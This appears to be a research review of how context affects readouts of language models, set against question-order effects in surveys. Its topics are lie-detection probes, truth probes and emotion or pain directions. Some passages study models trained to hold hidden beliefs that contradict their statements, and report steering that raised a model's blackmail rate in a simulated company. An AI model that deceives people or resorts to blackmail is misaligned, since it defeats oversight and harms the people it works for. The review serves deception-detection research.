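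These results also depend on what counts as a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues label a false statement as a lie even when the model is playing someone who believes it. In the expectation-inverted dataset, Ying and colleagues label the true statement as the lie because the model has been told to be dishonest. A probe that tracked only factual truth would score close to 1 on the first dataset and close to 0 on the second. A researcher needs to check that both datasets define a lie the same way before treating a low transfer score as a failure of the probe.

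A probe that passes several tests for known confounds can still fail on a new dataset. On Gemma 4 31B, the probe that uses the follow-up question "Did you lie?" was almost perfect on the formatting test and on two others, one that set truth against the probability of the text and one that set it against a persona's private belief. But it scored only 0.171 with the shared persona prompt, so some other feature must have reversed its ranking.

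That probe comes from *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026), which also examined how well detectors transfer from lies that a prompt requests to lies that training has instilled. Across 31 models, four detectors, including two activation probes, tended to detect requested lies better in more capable models. On 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradict what they say, every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse. A judge that read the models' written reasoning still reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82. This was partly because Cooney had used the same reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs, which favours models whose beliefs show up there.

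## Does what came before change the reading, as it does in surveys?

The persona prompts that caused errors in some of von Klinski and colleagues' lie detectors came before the question, which stayed the same. Survey researchers have known for decades that people may answer the same question differently depending on which questions they have just answered. They call this a context effect and have a detailed theory of how it arises. Recent experiments on language models let us check how much of that theory applies to activations.

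### Two experiments on question order

In 1979 Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked Americans two questions about abortion in random order. One was whether a pregnant woman should be able to get a legal abortion if she "is married and does not want any more children". The other was whether she should be able to get one if there was a strong chance of a serious defect in the baby. On the question about the married woman, 60.7% said yes when it came first and 48.1% when it came second. The order made almost no difference to the question about a birth defect, with 84.0% saying yes when it came first and 83.0% when it came second.

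Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018), in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, repeated the experiment with 14 samples from 12 countries. In every sample except Japan's, fewer people supported the married woman's abortion when that question came second, although the drop in one of the two American samples could have been due to chance. The drops ranged from 3.4 percentage points in Sweden to 20.8 in one of the German samples.

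Answers can also move the other way. In September 1997 Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether President Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and whether Vice President Al Gore was. Half were asked about Clinton first and the other half about Gore first. David Moore analysed the results in 2002, and *Quantum Circuit Components for Cognitive Decision-Making* (Widdows, Rani and Pothos, 2023) quotes them.

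| Honest and trustworthy? | Asked first | Asked second |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 50% | 57% |
| Gore | 68% | 60% |

The gap between the two men was 18 points when each came first and 3 points when each came second. With about 500 people in each half, sampling error alone could produce differences of about 6 points, so the shifts are probably real but their exact size is uncertain.

Researchers call it assimilation when answers move towards the earlier item, as they did for Clinton and Gore, and contrast when answers move away from it, as they did for abortion.

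### Four steps at which context can act

*Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988) divides answering an attitude question into four steps: interpreting the question, retrieving relevant beliefs and feelings, combining them into a judgment, and reporting an answer. Earlier questions can affect any of these steps.

Interpretation matters most when the topic is unfamiliar. Tourangeau and Rasinski asked people about the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure US bill. After a block of questions about inflation, 27.5% favoured the bill, compared with 12.5% after neutral questions. People seem to have inferred that the bill was meant to fight inflation. When the inflation questions were scattered through the survey, only 8.8% favoured it. In a similar experiment, the effect disappeared when the question included an explanation of the issue.

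At the retrieval step, an earlier question makes some beliefs easier to recall. People first asked about women's rights supported legal abortion more than people first asked about traditional values did. Tourangeau and Rasinski expect this effect mainly in people with mixed views, because committed supporters and opponents would recall much the same beliefs whichever questions came first.

The judgment step depends on the standard a person applies. In 1948, 37% of Americans said the United States should admit Communist reporters. The share was 73% among those who had first been asked whether a Communist country should admit American reporters, apparently because that question had brought fairness to mind. A standard can also produce contrast, as in one experiment where people who had recalled a happy event rated their present lives lower than people who had recalled an unhappy one. When people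 recalled the event vividly, the effect reversed, probably because the memory changed their mood.

In the last step, people may adjust an answer before giving it. Some do this to appear consistent with their earlier answers. Others, after several answers on one side of an issue, give one on the other side to avoid looking extreme.

The theory can explain both assimilation and contrast at nearly every step, which makes it hard to refute. Tourangeau and Rasinski acknowledge that they often can't predict which will occur. The fairness explanation has passed a stricter test. It implies that order should matter only when people favour one of the two groups they are asked about. Stark and colleagues tested this by asking whether businesses and labour unions should be allowed to spend money on elections. Order effects appeared in six of the seven samples where people favoured one group over the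 other, and in none of the four where people treated them alike.

The abortion effect is more reliable, having replicated in many countries, but its cause is less clear. After the birth-defect question, people may take the question about a married woman who wants no more children to exclude birth defects, or her reason may seem weaker by comparison. Both explanations require people to find a birth defect the stronger reason. In Norway, 85.9% supported abortion for each reason when its question came first, yet support in the married woman's case fell to 75.2% when her question came second. Stark and colleagues see this as evidence against both explanations, but it isn't decisive, since a person can say yes to both questions and still find one reason much stronger.

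### How large are the effects on life satisfaction?

Happiness surveys often include a question about one part of life before a question about life as a whole. In one survey, fewer people called themselves "very happy" overall when they had just rated their marriages. They may have taken the general question to exclude marriage. But Schuman and Presser found that this result doesn't always replicate and can reverse. Tourangeau and Rasinski suggest that after many specific questions, people treat the general one as a summary that includes the parts they were just asked about.

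The best-known evidence of a large effect is a 1988 study by Fritz Strack, Leonard Martin and Norbert Schwarz. They asked American students how satisfied they were with life and how often they went on dates. The correlation between the two answers was −0.12 when the life satisfaction question came first and 0.66 when the dating question came first. But in a 2005 meta-analysis, Ulrich Schimmack and Shigehiro Oishi found that order effects on life satisfaction were small on average, because people mostly draw on things that come to mind regardless of the order.

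Some questions nevertheless have a large effect on later answers. Angus Deaton reported in 2012 that Americans rated their lives much lower when Gallup's daily survey began with questions about politics. The drop was far larger than the one during the worst of the financial crisis. A researcher who didn't know the questionnaire had changed could have mistaken the drop for a real decline in national well-being.

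### Is there a true answer underneath?

One interpretation is that a context effect is an error. In this view, each person has an attitude, and their answer equals that attitude plus random noise and a shift caused by the context. A good survey should then remove the shift or average it out.

John Zaller and Stanley Feldman rejected this picture in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992). They argued that most people have no single attitude on most issues, only a collection of partly conflicting considerations, and answer from whichever ones come to mind. Suppose someone has six considerations in favour of a policy and four against. They can answer no after a question that brings the four to mind, and yes after one that brings up the six. Neither answer distorts a stored yes or no. The collection of considerations is stable, but researchers would have to ask in several contexts to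 learn what it contains.

Tourangeau and Rasinski hold that attitudes are stable structures in memory, but that people work out each answer on the spot from a sample of what those structures contain. They also point out that some context effects last, for example when a question makes someone notice for the first time that a principle of fairness applies.

In models from quantum probability, answering a question changes the person's state. Widdows and colleagues describe a model in which the state is a vector and each possible answer is an axis. The probability of an answer is the squared cosine of the angle between the state and that answer's axis. Once the person answers, their state lies along the axis for the answer they gave, and the probabilities for the next question are calculated from this new state.

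Suppose the "yes" axes for Gore and Clinton are 30 and 60 degrees from the initial state, on the same side. Moving a question from first to second lowers the probability of a yes for Gore from 0.75 to 0.375 and raises it for Clinton from 0.25 to 0.625. The Gallup poll shifted in the same directions, although these made-up angles exaggerate the effect. The model reproduces assimilation without a stored answer to either question, but it doesn't show the psychological cause.

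### What pollsters do about it

Pollsters can measure an order effect with a split ballot, which randomly gives each half of the sample a different version of the questionnaire. Gallup's *How Question Order Affects Attitudes on Affirmative Action* describes one in which half the respondents first heard a question about affirmative action for women and the other half first heard one about affirmative action for racial minorities. Gallup also routinely rotates the order of related questions so that the published total averages over both orders.

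That average can still mislead. In *Which Administration Is More Culpable for Terrorist Attacks?*, Moore discusses a poll in which 54% said the Bush administration had not done enough to prevent attacks and 62% said the same of the Clinton administration. After comparing the results from the two question orders, Moore concluded that Americans might blame both about equally. Readers can make that comparison only if the pollster publishes the results for each order. The American Association for Public Opinion Research, the main US professional body for pollsters, requires its members to disclose the exact wording of questions and any earlier questions that might have affected the answers.

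Context effects matter less when the differences being compared are large. Stark and colleagues correlated the countries' results when a question came first with their results when it came second. The correlation was 0.91 for the question about the married woman and 0.99 for the one about a birth defect. Countries differed so much, from 41% support in Japan to 93% in Sweden for the married woman's abortion, that question order barely changed their ranking. In Noël's study, the Qwen2.5 models differed so little from one another that changing the framing could reverse their ranking.

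### Replaying a conversation to a model

A model's activation at one token can depend on all the text before it, so a readout may change even when the text it scores stays the same. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested this on Gemma 3 27B, a chat model from Google.

They wrote yes-or-no questions about basic facts, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. The correct answer was yes for half of them and no for the rest. They ran each question through the model twice, once with "Yes" as the model's answer and once with "No", and recorded the activation at the answer token. A logistic probe trained on these activations learned to separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

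Lampinen and colleagues preceded the questions with a short conversation in which the user announced that it was "opposite day" and the model gave two deliberately wrong answers. This first probe then scored incorrect answers as more factual than correct ones. A probe for ethical answers reversed in the same way. Both probes may have tracked the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true or ethical one.

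Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new factuality probe on questions with and without the opposite-day conversation. To succeed on both, the probe had to separate true answers from false ones even when the model had been told to give false ones.

They summarised its results with a margin score. If φ(q, a) is the probe's score for answer a to question q, before conversion to a probability, and a⁺ and a⁻ are the correct and incorrect answers, then

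margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)],

where the sum runs over all the questions. Suppose that the correct answers to two questions score 3 and 1, and the incorrect ones −2 and 0. The margin is 5 + 1 = 6. If the scores of the correct and incorrect answers swap, it becomes −6.

A negative margin can't result from a conversation lowering every score by the same amount, because that leaves the margin unchanged. It also can't result from a conversation raising the score of every "Yes", provided that yes and no are correct equally often, because the gains on half of the questions cancel the losses on the other half.

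Lampinen and colleagues then replayed two conversations that Gemma had not produced. In one, from earlier research, a model discusses its consciousness. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. After each turn, they measured the margin on general facts and on questions about the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences). The margin stayed roughly the same on general facts but became negative on questions about the topic, meaning the probe now scored the incorrect answers as more factual than the correct ones.

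The model's own answers changed in a similar way. The table shows the percentage that were correct.

| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

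The stability of general facts is slightly less impressive than it looks, because Lampinen and colleagues chose the layer partly by how well the probe classified general facts in these same conversations. That favours layers where the classification of those facts stays stable. However, the contrast between general and topic questions appeared at every layer where the probe worked reliably.

The model also answered the topic questions less reliably to begin with. In surveys, context has more effect on people with mixed views, and something similar could be true of models. A conversation that argued for a false claim about basic physics would help separate the effect of the topic from the effect of prior uncertainty. The model's answers to basic questions can change too, since only 11.8% of its answers about general facts were correct during opposite day, but that change came from an explicit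 instruction instead of persuasion.

The reversal also varied with model size: it was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and largely absent in the 4-billion-parameter one. Lampinen and colleagues can't tell whether size itself is the cause or whether the smallest model is worse at using a long context. Either way, the same context may shift the readings of large models more than those of small ones, and someone comparing models of different sizes could mistake that for a difference in the state itself.

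### A change of belief or a change of role?

Lampinen and colleagues favour role-play as the explanation. On this view, the model continues the text as a particular character, and its activations represent what fits that character. If the model has already claimed to be conscious in the conversation, that claim fits the character. The reversal therefore doesn't require the model to have learned or come to believe anything new.

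The paper's best evidence is a scripted argument between two copies of a language model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. After a few turns, the margin swung back and forth depending on which copy the model was playing. This suggests that the margin reflects a role rather than a lasting belief, which would be unlikely to change at every turn.

Fiction had a much weaker effect. The margin barely moved after the model wrote a science-fiction story, at the user's request, about a civilisation inside the sun. It moved somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model that shared Gemma's name, but far less than after the conversations. This also fits the role-play explanation, because a storyteller isn't committed to what happens in the story. But the stories differ from the conversations in other ways, such as taking a single exchange rather than building up a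 position over several turns. A closer comparison would have the model defend the story's claims in its own voice over as many turns.

Whether Gemma wrote its own side of the conversation made little difference. When Lampinen and colleagues reused the user's half of the consciousness conversation and let Gemma reply, the margin reversed much as before.

They also added a turn to the chakras conversation in which the user says that the model has been under evaluation and asks it to review its answers. The model's scripted reply criticises its earlier answers. The margin on chakras moved back towards the correct answers but didn't become positive. The margin on general facts unexpectedly fell, although the model still answered 94.8% of those questions correctly. So a readout can weaken while the behaviour it is supposed to explain hardly changes.

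Alternatively, the probe may never have measured factuality alone. It had learned to ignore one kind of reversal, the opposite-day instruction, but may have depended on some other feature that the new conversations changed. When Ying and colleagues trained probes jointly on several kinds of text, they found directions that no single kind had revealed. Similarly, if Lampinen and colleagues trained a probe on dozens of conversations that pushed the model in different ways, it might find a direction that stays the same across them. If it still failed on new conversations, that would strengthen the case that the model has no context-free representation of these answers, or at least none that a linear probe can find.

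Another problem with the consciousness questions is that the researchers had to decide that "no" was the factual answer to questions such as whether the model experiences qualia. They included the chakras conversation partly because its answers are less ambiguous. Still, the evidence comes mainly from two conversations, and it is thinner for most other models. Qwen3 14B showed the same reversal on opposite day, but it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly without any conversation, so there was no reliable baseline for measuring a change.

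Context can also change the effect of altering activations, so an intervention that works in one long conversation may not work in another. Lampinen and colleagues fitted a separate direction that predicted, from activations just before the answer, whether the correct answer was yes. With no earlier conversation, pushing activations along this direction made the model say yes more often. The same push made it say yes less often after the chakras conversation, but worked roughly as intended after the consciousness conversation.

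### One sentence before another

A whole conversation changes many things at once. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested a much smaller change by placing one or a few premises before a statement. They used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, and OLMo-7B with and without training to follow instructions.

One set of statements came from school science questions. For example, the premise might be that December falls in winter in New York, and the statement might be that New York's days are shortest in December. The researchers marked each premise as correct or incorrect and read the activation at the full stop after the statement. They trained some probes on statements alone and others on statements that followed a premise.

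Even probes trained on statements alone responded to premises. The effect was clearest for captions of pictures that the model couldn't see, where it had little other information. In Llama-2-7B, one probe of this kind gave an average probability of 0.65 to captions that the premise supported and 0.35 to captions that it contradicted. This context effect is sensible, since the premise is evidence about the caption.

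Irrelevant premises had an effect as well. Schouten and colleagues replaced the letters of a premise with random characters, or used a premise that had no bearing on the statement. They divided the resulting change in probability, ignoring its sign, by the change that the real premise had caused:

error = |p(statement after irrelevant premise) − p(statement alone)| / |p(statement after real premise) − p(statement alone)|.

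A value of 0 means irrelevant text has no effect, and 1 means it has as large an effect as real evidence. For a probe trained on science statements alone, the value averaged 0.89 with scrambled premises and 0.85 with unrelated ones. For a probe at the same layer trained on statements that followed premises, it averaged 0.43 with scrambled premises and 0.56 with unrelated ones.

These ratios can exaggerate the problem because they are large whenever the real premise had little effect, although Schouten and colleagues trimmed extreme values before averaging. Some of the unrelated science premises may also have had a slight bearing on the statement, since they had been considered as relevant premises and rejected. Neither point explains why the errors fell so much when the training texts included premises. Part of the shift must come from applying a probe to texts unlike the ones it was trained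 on, as also happens in transfer between datasets.

Marking a premise as incorrect had less effect than the label's meaning would suggest. The science probe trained on statements alone gave supported statements an average of 0.75 when the premise was marked correct and 0.61 when it was marked incorrect. For contradicted statements, the averages were 0.25 and 0.39. The gap between supported and contradicted statements therefore shrank from 0.50 to 0.22.

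Schouten and colleagues distinguish three things that such a probe might measure. A prior belief ignores the premise. A conditional belief accepts what the text says about the premise, so a denial should remove or reverse the premise's effect. A marginal belief depends on the model's own estimate of whether the premise is true, so it should be the same whether the text affirms or denies the premise. The probe's results lie between conditional and marginal belief. Part of the remaining gap may reflect the model's prior information about the statements.

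In a search across layers, no probe judged statements accurately without also responding to the premises. This is the most direct evidence so far on whether a model has a stored answer that context merely disturbs. It suggests that a statement's truth and the influence of its context are mixed together wherever these probes can read them. However, the models are small by current standards, and a different kind of readout might separate the two.

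### How far does the survey model carry over?

The interpretation step plausibly has a counterpart in language models. The meaning of "Do you experience qualia?" depends on who "you" is, and a conversation can change that from an AI assistant to a character who claims to be conscious. If role-play explains the reversal, the effect is much like the one in the Monetary Control Bill survey, where earlier questions changed what people thought the question was about. Clearer wording removed the effect in that survey. An equivalent test would be to ask whether the language model Gemma, made by Google, has subjective experiences, and check whether the margin still reverses. Lampinen and colleagues don't report such a test.

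There is more direct evidence that models have a counterpart to retrieval, where an earlier question makes some beliefs easier to recall. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens. Schouten and colleagues tested whether earlier statements affect later ones by editing the activations of premises in Llama-2-13B, moving them towards "false" along the truth direction without changing the text. The probability of statements that the premises supported fell by up to about 10 percentage points, and the probability of statements they contradicted rose. A statement's position on the truth direction therefore affects the position of the next. Survey researchers can't run this test because they can't edit a single memory in a respondent.

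The retrieval step doesn't explain the effect of scrambled premises, because random letters can't remind anyone of a relevant belief. The effect looks more like a fault in the measuring instrument. In survey theory, a shift after an earlier question comes from the respondent, but a shift in a readout may come from the model, the probe or both.

The evidence that earlier text changes judgment is weak. After the consciousness conversation, the scores of both correct and incorrect answers moved somewhat towards "not factual". This could reflect a change in the standard of comparison, but it could equally be drift in the probe. Neither study tested for contrast, for instance by checking whether a slightly inaccurate statement scores as more factual after an absurd one. Researchers can also create contrast themselves by subtracting a batch's average activation before scoring, which makes each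 text's score depend on the other texts in the batch.

A person may hide a judgment to seem consistent, and one reason to read a model's activations is to avoid relying on reports that may be adjusted in this way. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiment, the answer was already in the text, so the model didn't have to choose one. The margin reversed anyway, so the effect isn't limited to choosing an answer. But activations at the answer token may still represent how well that answer fits the conversation so far, and pressure to be consistent could affect the reading even when the model reports nothing.

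Asking a person a question can change the person, as the quantum models assume, but projecting an activation on a direction doesn't change the activation. A survey respondent also can't forget the first question before answering the second, so a pollster has to compare different groups of people and can estimate only the average effect of order. A language model's weights stay fixed while it processes a conversation, so a researcher can start again with an empty context, run the same model through every order, and measure the effect on each question separately.

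## Do findings about a model's emotions depend on the texts used to find them?

Researchers can't check an emotion readout against known facts, as they can a truth probe, because nobody knows what a language model feels, if it feels anything. They have to start from texts in which an emotion is clear, and in most of these texts the emotion belongs to someone other than the model.

This makes it easy to confuse representing the concept of fear with being in a functional state of fear, though either could be true of a model that feels nothing. A model represents the concept if its activations carry information about fear in the text, just as they may carry information about Paris. It is in a functional state of fear if its own situation causes an internal change that affects its processing and behaviour roughly as fear affects an animal's.

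### Directions from stories about characters

In *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from their employer, Anthropic. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) described their method and applied it to another model.

Claude wrote 205,200 short stories, each about a character with one of 171 emotions. Every emotion appeared equally often with each of 100 topics, and the prompt told Claude never to name the emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues ran the stories through the model and averaged each story's activations from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be clear. If μₑ is the mean over all the stories about emotion e, the direction for that emotion is

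vₑ = μₑ − (1/171) Σ μⱼ,

where the sum runs over all 171 emotions. They also ran emotionally neutral dialogues between a person and an AI through the model, found the main directions along which those activations varied, and removed these from every vₑ.

Subtracting the overall mean removes whatever all the stories share, such as being fiction, but it can't remove anything specific to how the model represents an emotion in a fictional character.

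The 171 vectors varied most along a direction that correlated with human ratings of valence, or how pleasant an emotion is, at 0.81. The next direction correlated with arousal, or how intense and activated an emotion is, at 0.66. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, report that pushing activations towards "desperate" and away from "calm" raised the rate of blackmail in a simulated company from 22% to 72%, while the opposite push lowered it to 0%. Sofroniew and colleagues concluded that Claude has "functional emotions", without claiming that it feels them.

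The stories alone show only that Claude has concepts of characters' emotions. Evidence about speakers came from conversations. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) reports that Claude represents the present speaker's emotion separately from the other speaker's, and that the present speaker's directions overlap with those from the stories. If roughly the same direction represents fear in a character, a user and the assistant, a high fear score doesn't show which of them the fear belongs to.

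### What the replications varied

Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, repeated the analysis on two open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Each model wrote nine stories per emotion, and the researchers ran both sets through both models. The table gives the highest correlation with human ratings at any layer.

| Model | Author of the stories | Valence | Arousal |
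|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | Apertus-8B | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus-8B | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |

The valence result hardly depends on which model wrote the stories, but the arousal result does. A researcher with only Apertus's stories would conclude that both models barely organise emotions by arousal. Gemma's stories gave higher arousal correlations in both models, so the difference comes from the stories rather than from a match between a model and its own writing.

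Van der Ben and colleagues varied the model, the layer and the stories' author. But they always used stories, attributed the emotion to a character, and averaged activations over the story's tokens. The correlations of 0.83 and 0.76 therefore show that the pattern isn't peculiar to Claude, but they provide no evidence about whether it concerns a model's own state.

Hollowell used the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which has had no training as an assistant. With a new set of 205,200 stories written by Claude, the correlations were 0.72 for valence and 0.67 for arousal. Hollowell doesn't count arousal as replicated, because it appeared only in late layers and only with all 171 emotions. The base model still arranges emotions much as Claude does, so the arrangement can't by itself be evidence that an assistant has emotions.

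Part of the arrangement is already present in the words. When Hollowell used the vectors the model assigns to tokens before any layer processes them, the correlation was still 0.48 for valence, but only 0.18 for arousal. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) proposes a similar baseline that builds emotion directions from word vectors that stay the same in every context. These vectors can't contain a state of the model, so they indicate how much of a result the stories' vocabulary could produce.

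Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, used Reddit comments by real people. They placed each comment in a prompt that asked the model to name the emotion, and averaged the activations over all the tokens. The arrangement of emotions matched human valence and arousal ratings better than chance at 36 of 42 layers in Gemma-2-9B and 17 of 32 in Mistral-7B, so the arrangement isn't just a product of machine-written fiction. But asking a model to name an emotion is bound to bring up the concept. Choi and Weber also kept only the comments that the model had labelled correctly, about 19% of the total for Gemma and 14% for Mistral.

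Two sets of texts can also give the same arrangement of emotions along different directions in the model's activations, just as two maps can show the same cities with north pointing different ways. A correlation with human ratings can't reveal this difference.

### Pain, and what to compare it with

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, looked for a pain direction in the activations of 25 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They wrote sentences about physical, psychological, social, moral (being forced to act against one's values) and cognitive (such as repeated failure) pain. Their control sentences covered fear, other negative emotions, bad events, harmless bodily sensations and neutral facts. They added "I feel:" to each sentence and took the activation vector at the colon. To get the pain direction, they subtracted the mean vector for control sentences from the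 mean for painful ones, then removed the main directions along which the controls vary. On naturally worded sentences, the pain direction separated pain from the controls with AUROCs from 0.93 to 1.00.

Fear was among the controls used to find the pain direction, so the method subtracted much of what pain and fear share. The resulting direction had an average cosine of only 0.12 with the fear direction, which made the two look almost unrelated. When Tagliabue and colleagues built both directions by comparison with neutral sentences, the cosine rose to 0.58. The cosine between pain and negative emotion rose from 0.21 to 0.77.

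The measured similarity between pain and fear depends on which texts pain is compared with. Suppose an activation has two numbers, the first for general unpleasantness and the second for pain specifically. Painful sentences centre on (3,2), three unpleasant kinds of control, including fear, centre on (3,0), and two other kinds, including neutral sentences, centre on (0,0). Subtracting the neutral mean gives a direction of (3,2) for pain and (3,0) for fear, with a cosine of 0.83. If we instead subtract the mean of all five controls, (1.8,0), from the pain mean, the pain direction becomes (1.2,2) and its cosine with the fear direction falls to 0.51. The controls vary only in unpleasantness, so removing their main direction of variation from the pain direction leaves (0,2), which has a cosine of 0 with fear.

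Both directions are valid, but (3,2) represents everything that distinguishes pain from a neutral fact, while (0,2) represents only what distinguishes pain from other unpleasant things. A paper that reports pain as distinct from fear needs to specify which direction it used.

Another problem is that the ending "I feel:" prepares the model to name a feeling, so the vector at the colon may represent the word that would fit next, much as the vector after "Answer:" may represent a coming yes or no. Tagliabue and colleagues reply that their fear and sadness directions use the same ending and behave differently. The ending therefore doesn't cause the differences between the directions, but all of them could still represent the next word.

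### A valence axis from nine emotions

In *Nine Emotion Centroids*, Radwan (2026) collected activations from about 50 short narrative paragraphs for each of nine categories, such as anger, joy, tenderness and neutral. Radwan averaged the final-token vectors within each category and found the direction along which the nine averages varied most. In Llama-3-8B, this direction separated positive from negative sentences in a standard sentiment dataset with an AUROC of 0.772, compared with 0.828 for a probe trained on thousands of labelled examples. When Radwan collected activations from only the nine emotion words, the AUROC was 0.50, which is chance level.

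The paper's valence axis is almost perpendicular to directions from contrast pairs, with a mean absolute cosine of 0.038. The introduction says these pairs were "on identical concepts", but a later section shows that the directions were for about 100 yes-or-no categories and did not include a valence direction built from pairs. The result therefore doesn't show that two reasonable ways to find valence lead to entirely different directions. A cosine of 0.038 is unremarkable for unrelated concepts, since even random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a mean absolute cosine of about 0.012. A proper test would build a valence direction from the positive and negative paragraphs and compare it with the nine-category axis.

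Whether the name "valence axis" fits also depends on the data, because the method finds whatever varies most among the categories. When Radwan applied it to brain recordings of people watching emotional videos, joy and fear were at the same end of the axis, which suggests that the axis reflected arousal rather than valence.

### Whose emotion do these texts describe?

In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) built a valence direction from first-person passages that another Claude model wrote about states such as contentment and dread. The table compares this construction with the others.

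| Study | Whose emotion | Tokens | What the direction alone supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | A character's | Average from the 50th | A concept of a character's emotion |
| Van der Ben and colleagues | A character's | Average of all | The same, in two more models |
| Choi and Weber | A commenter's | Average of all | A concept of a writer's emotion |
| Radwan | A character's | Last | How pleasant a described situation is |
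| Tagliabue and colleagues | A narrator's ("I") | Colon after "I feel:" | A concept of a speaker's pain |
| Berg and Kaiser | A narrator's ("I") | Average of all | A concept of a narrator's good or bad state |

To learn about the model's own state, researchers have to apply the direction to texts in which something happens to the model. A text that uses the word "I" isn't enough, because "I" may refer to someone else.

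Tagliabue and colleagues did this with 420 short conversations, which they scored just before the model replied, in standard deviations from each model's average. Conversations where the user mistreated the model averaged +0.43, those where the user described their own suffering averaged −0.60, and neutral ones averaged −0.35. Mistreatment scored above user suffering in all 25 models. These two groups also differ in content, since the first contains insults and the second contains grief and illness. But when users aimed the same insults at themselves, the average fell from +0.58 to +0.12, so the target matters as well as the wording.

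In these conversations the model is also the next speaker, so Tagliabue and colleagues swapped the roles. They had the assistant mistreat the user and read the activation where the user was about to reply. Mistreatment still averaged +0.46. Giving the model the identity of a nurse or a talking teapot made little difference. When the lines appeared as dialogue in a book, the gap between mistreatment and suffering shrank to about a fifth of its size. The direction may therefore represent the pain of whoever is about to reply, but Tagliabue and colleagues consider it unsettled whose pain it is.

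In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) directed the same 20 insults and threats at the assistant, a coworker or the user, and compared each version with neutral requests in the same framing. At the late layer used to build the pain direction, harm to the assistant scored lowest in all three models tested. When Ferrara rebuilt the direction at every layer, harm to the assistant scored clearly highest at 3 of 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B, 6 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B and 15 of 64 in Qwen2.5-32B, so the choice of layer can reverse the conclusion.

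### Do emotions need a uniform signature?

Goldenberg and Gross object that human emotions have no uniform neural signatures. They cite a meta-analysis of brain-imaging studies that found no consistent or specific link between emotions and brain regions, and later work in which brain patterns for the same emotion varied between people and occasions. A single, consistent fear direction in a model therefore seems to them more like a representation of the concept of fear than fear itself.

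The directions are weaker evidence of consistency than they seem, because averaging thousands of stories gives one stable vector per emotion however much the individual stories differ. Averaging did the same for the varied pairs in Manek's contrast set. To test this objection, researchers would need to measure how much activations vary between stories about the same emotion. Even then, finding variation might not settle the question, because a concept can vary with context too.

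Functional tests are a better reply, because they identify a state by its causes and effects, regardless of its signature. Berg and Kaiser had models write about two meaningless places, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". They then reprocessed the same text, adding the valence direction to activations only in the passages about one zone. Finally, they stopped adding the direction and asked the model to choose a zone. In five of seven models, more positive steering made the model more likely to choose the steered zone, even though the visible text was the same. They also gave OLMo-2-32B a tool that cancelled the steering, without explaining what it did. The model used the tool on about 35% of turns under strong negative steering, 7% under random steering and 4–5% under positive steering.

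They also tested OLMo at several stages of training. The valence direction was nearly the same throughout, but it had little effect on the base model's choices. That effect emerged mainly when training taught the model which replies people prefer.

These results show that the concept affects more than wording, but they don't establish that the state belongs to the model. When the passages described visits by someone called Maya, the effect on the model's own choice was 0.99 to 1.08 times the original. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the push mainly gives the zone a value, which then influences whoever is choosing.

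The pain direction produced different behaviour. Tagliabue and colleagues gave OLMo the same kind of tool, and it cancelled the pain direction on 2–5% of turns, compared with 7–9% for random directions. This may be because the contrast set for pain removes much of the general unpleasantness, while the one for valence keeps it. The experiments were separate, so this comparison is only suggestive. Ferrara tested whether models could report the state. Qwen2.5-32B never named pain in 2,880 trials with the pain direction added, although a probe could distinguish pain from sadness almost perfectly.

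Goldenberg and Gross also require an emotion to reorganise processing, for instance by narrowing attention. They argue that a language model can't reorganise its processing because each pass through it has a fixed structure. But the weight that an attention head gives to each earlier token depends on the activations, so attention can shift within that structure. Researchers could test whether pushing a model towards fear makes it attend more to threatening words, which the choice and tool-use tests don't measure.

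### A crossed design for emotion

The existing studies change whose emotion it is, the genre and the tokens together, so we can't tell from their results how much each one matters. A crossed design would test every combination of the three.

Researchers could describe the same event, such as losing three months of work an hour before a review, as happening to a third person, the user or the assistant. They could write each description as a story, an ordinary conversation or a work log. They would put each text inside a short chat, so that they could read activations at the end of the event, just before the assistant's turn and just before the user's turn. With 50 events, each in one neutral and six emotional versions, this would require 50 × 7 × 3 × 3 = 3,150 texts, far fewer than Sofroniew and colleagues used.

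Subtracting the neutral version within each combination cancels whatever the owner, genre and position contribute regardless of emotion. Suppose that what remains for fear is a shared part s plus a part r that depends on whose fear it is. If these parts are perpendicular and the owner-specific parts are equally long, the cosine between two owners' directions is

|s|² / (|s|² + |r|²).

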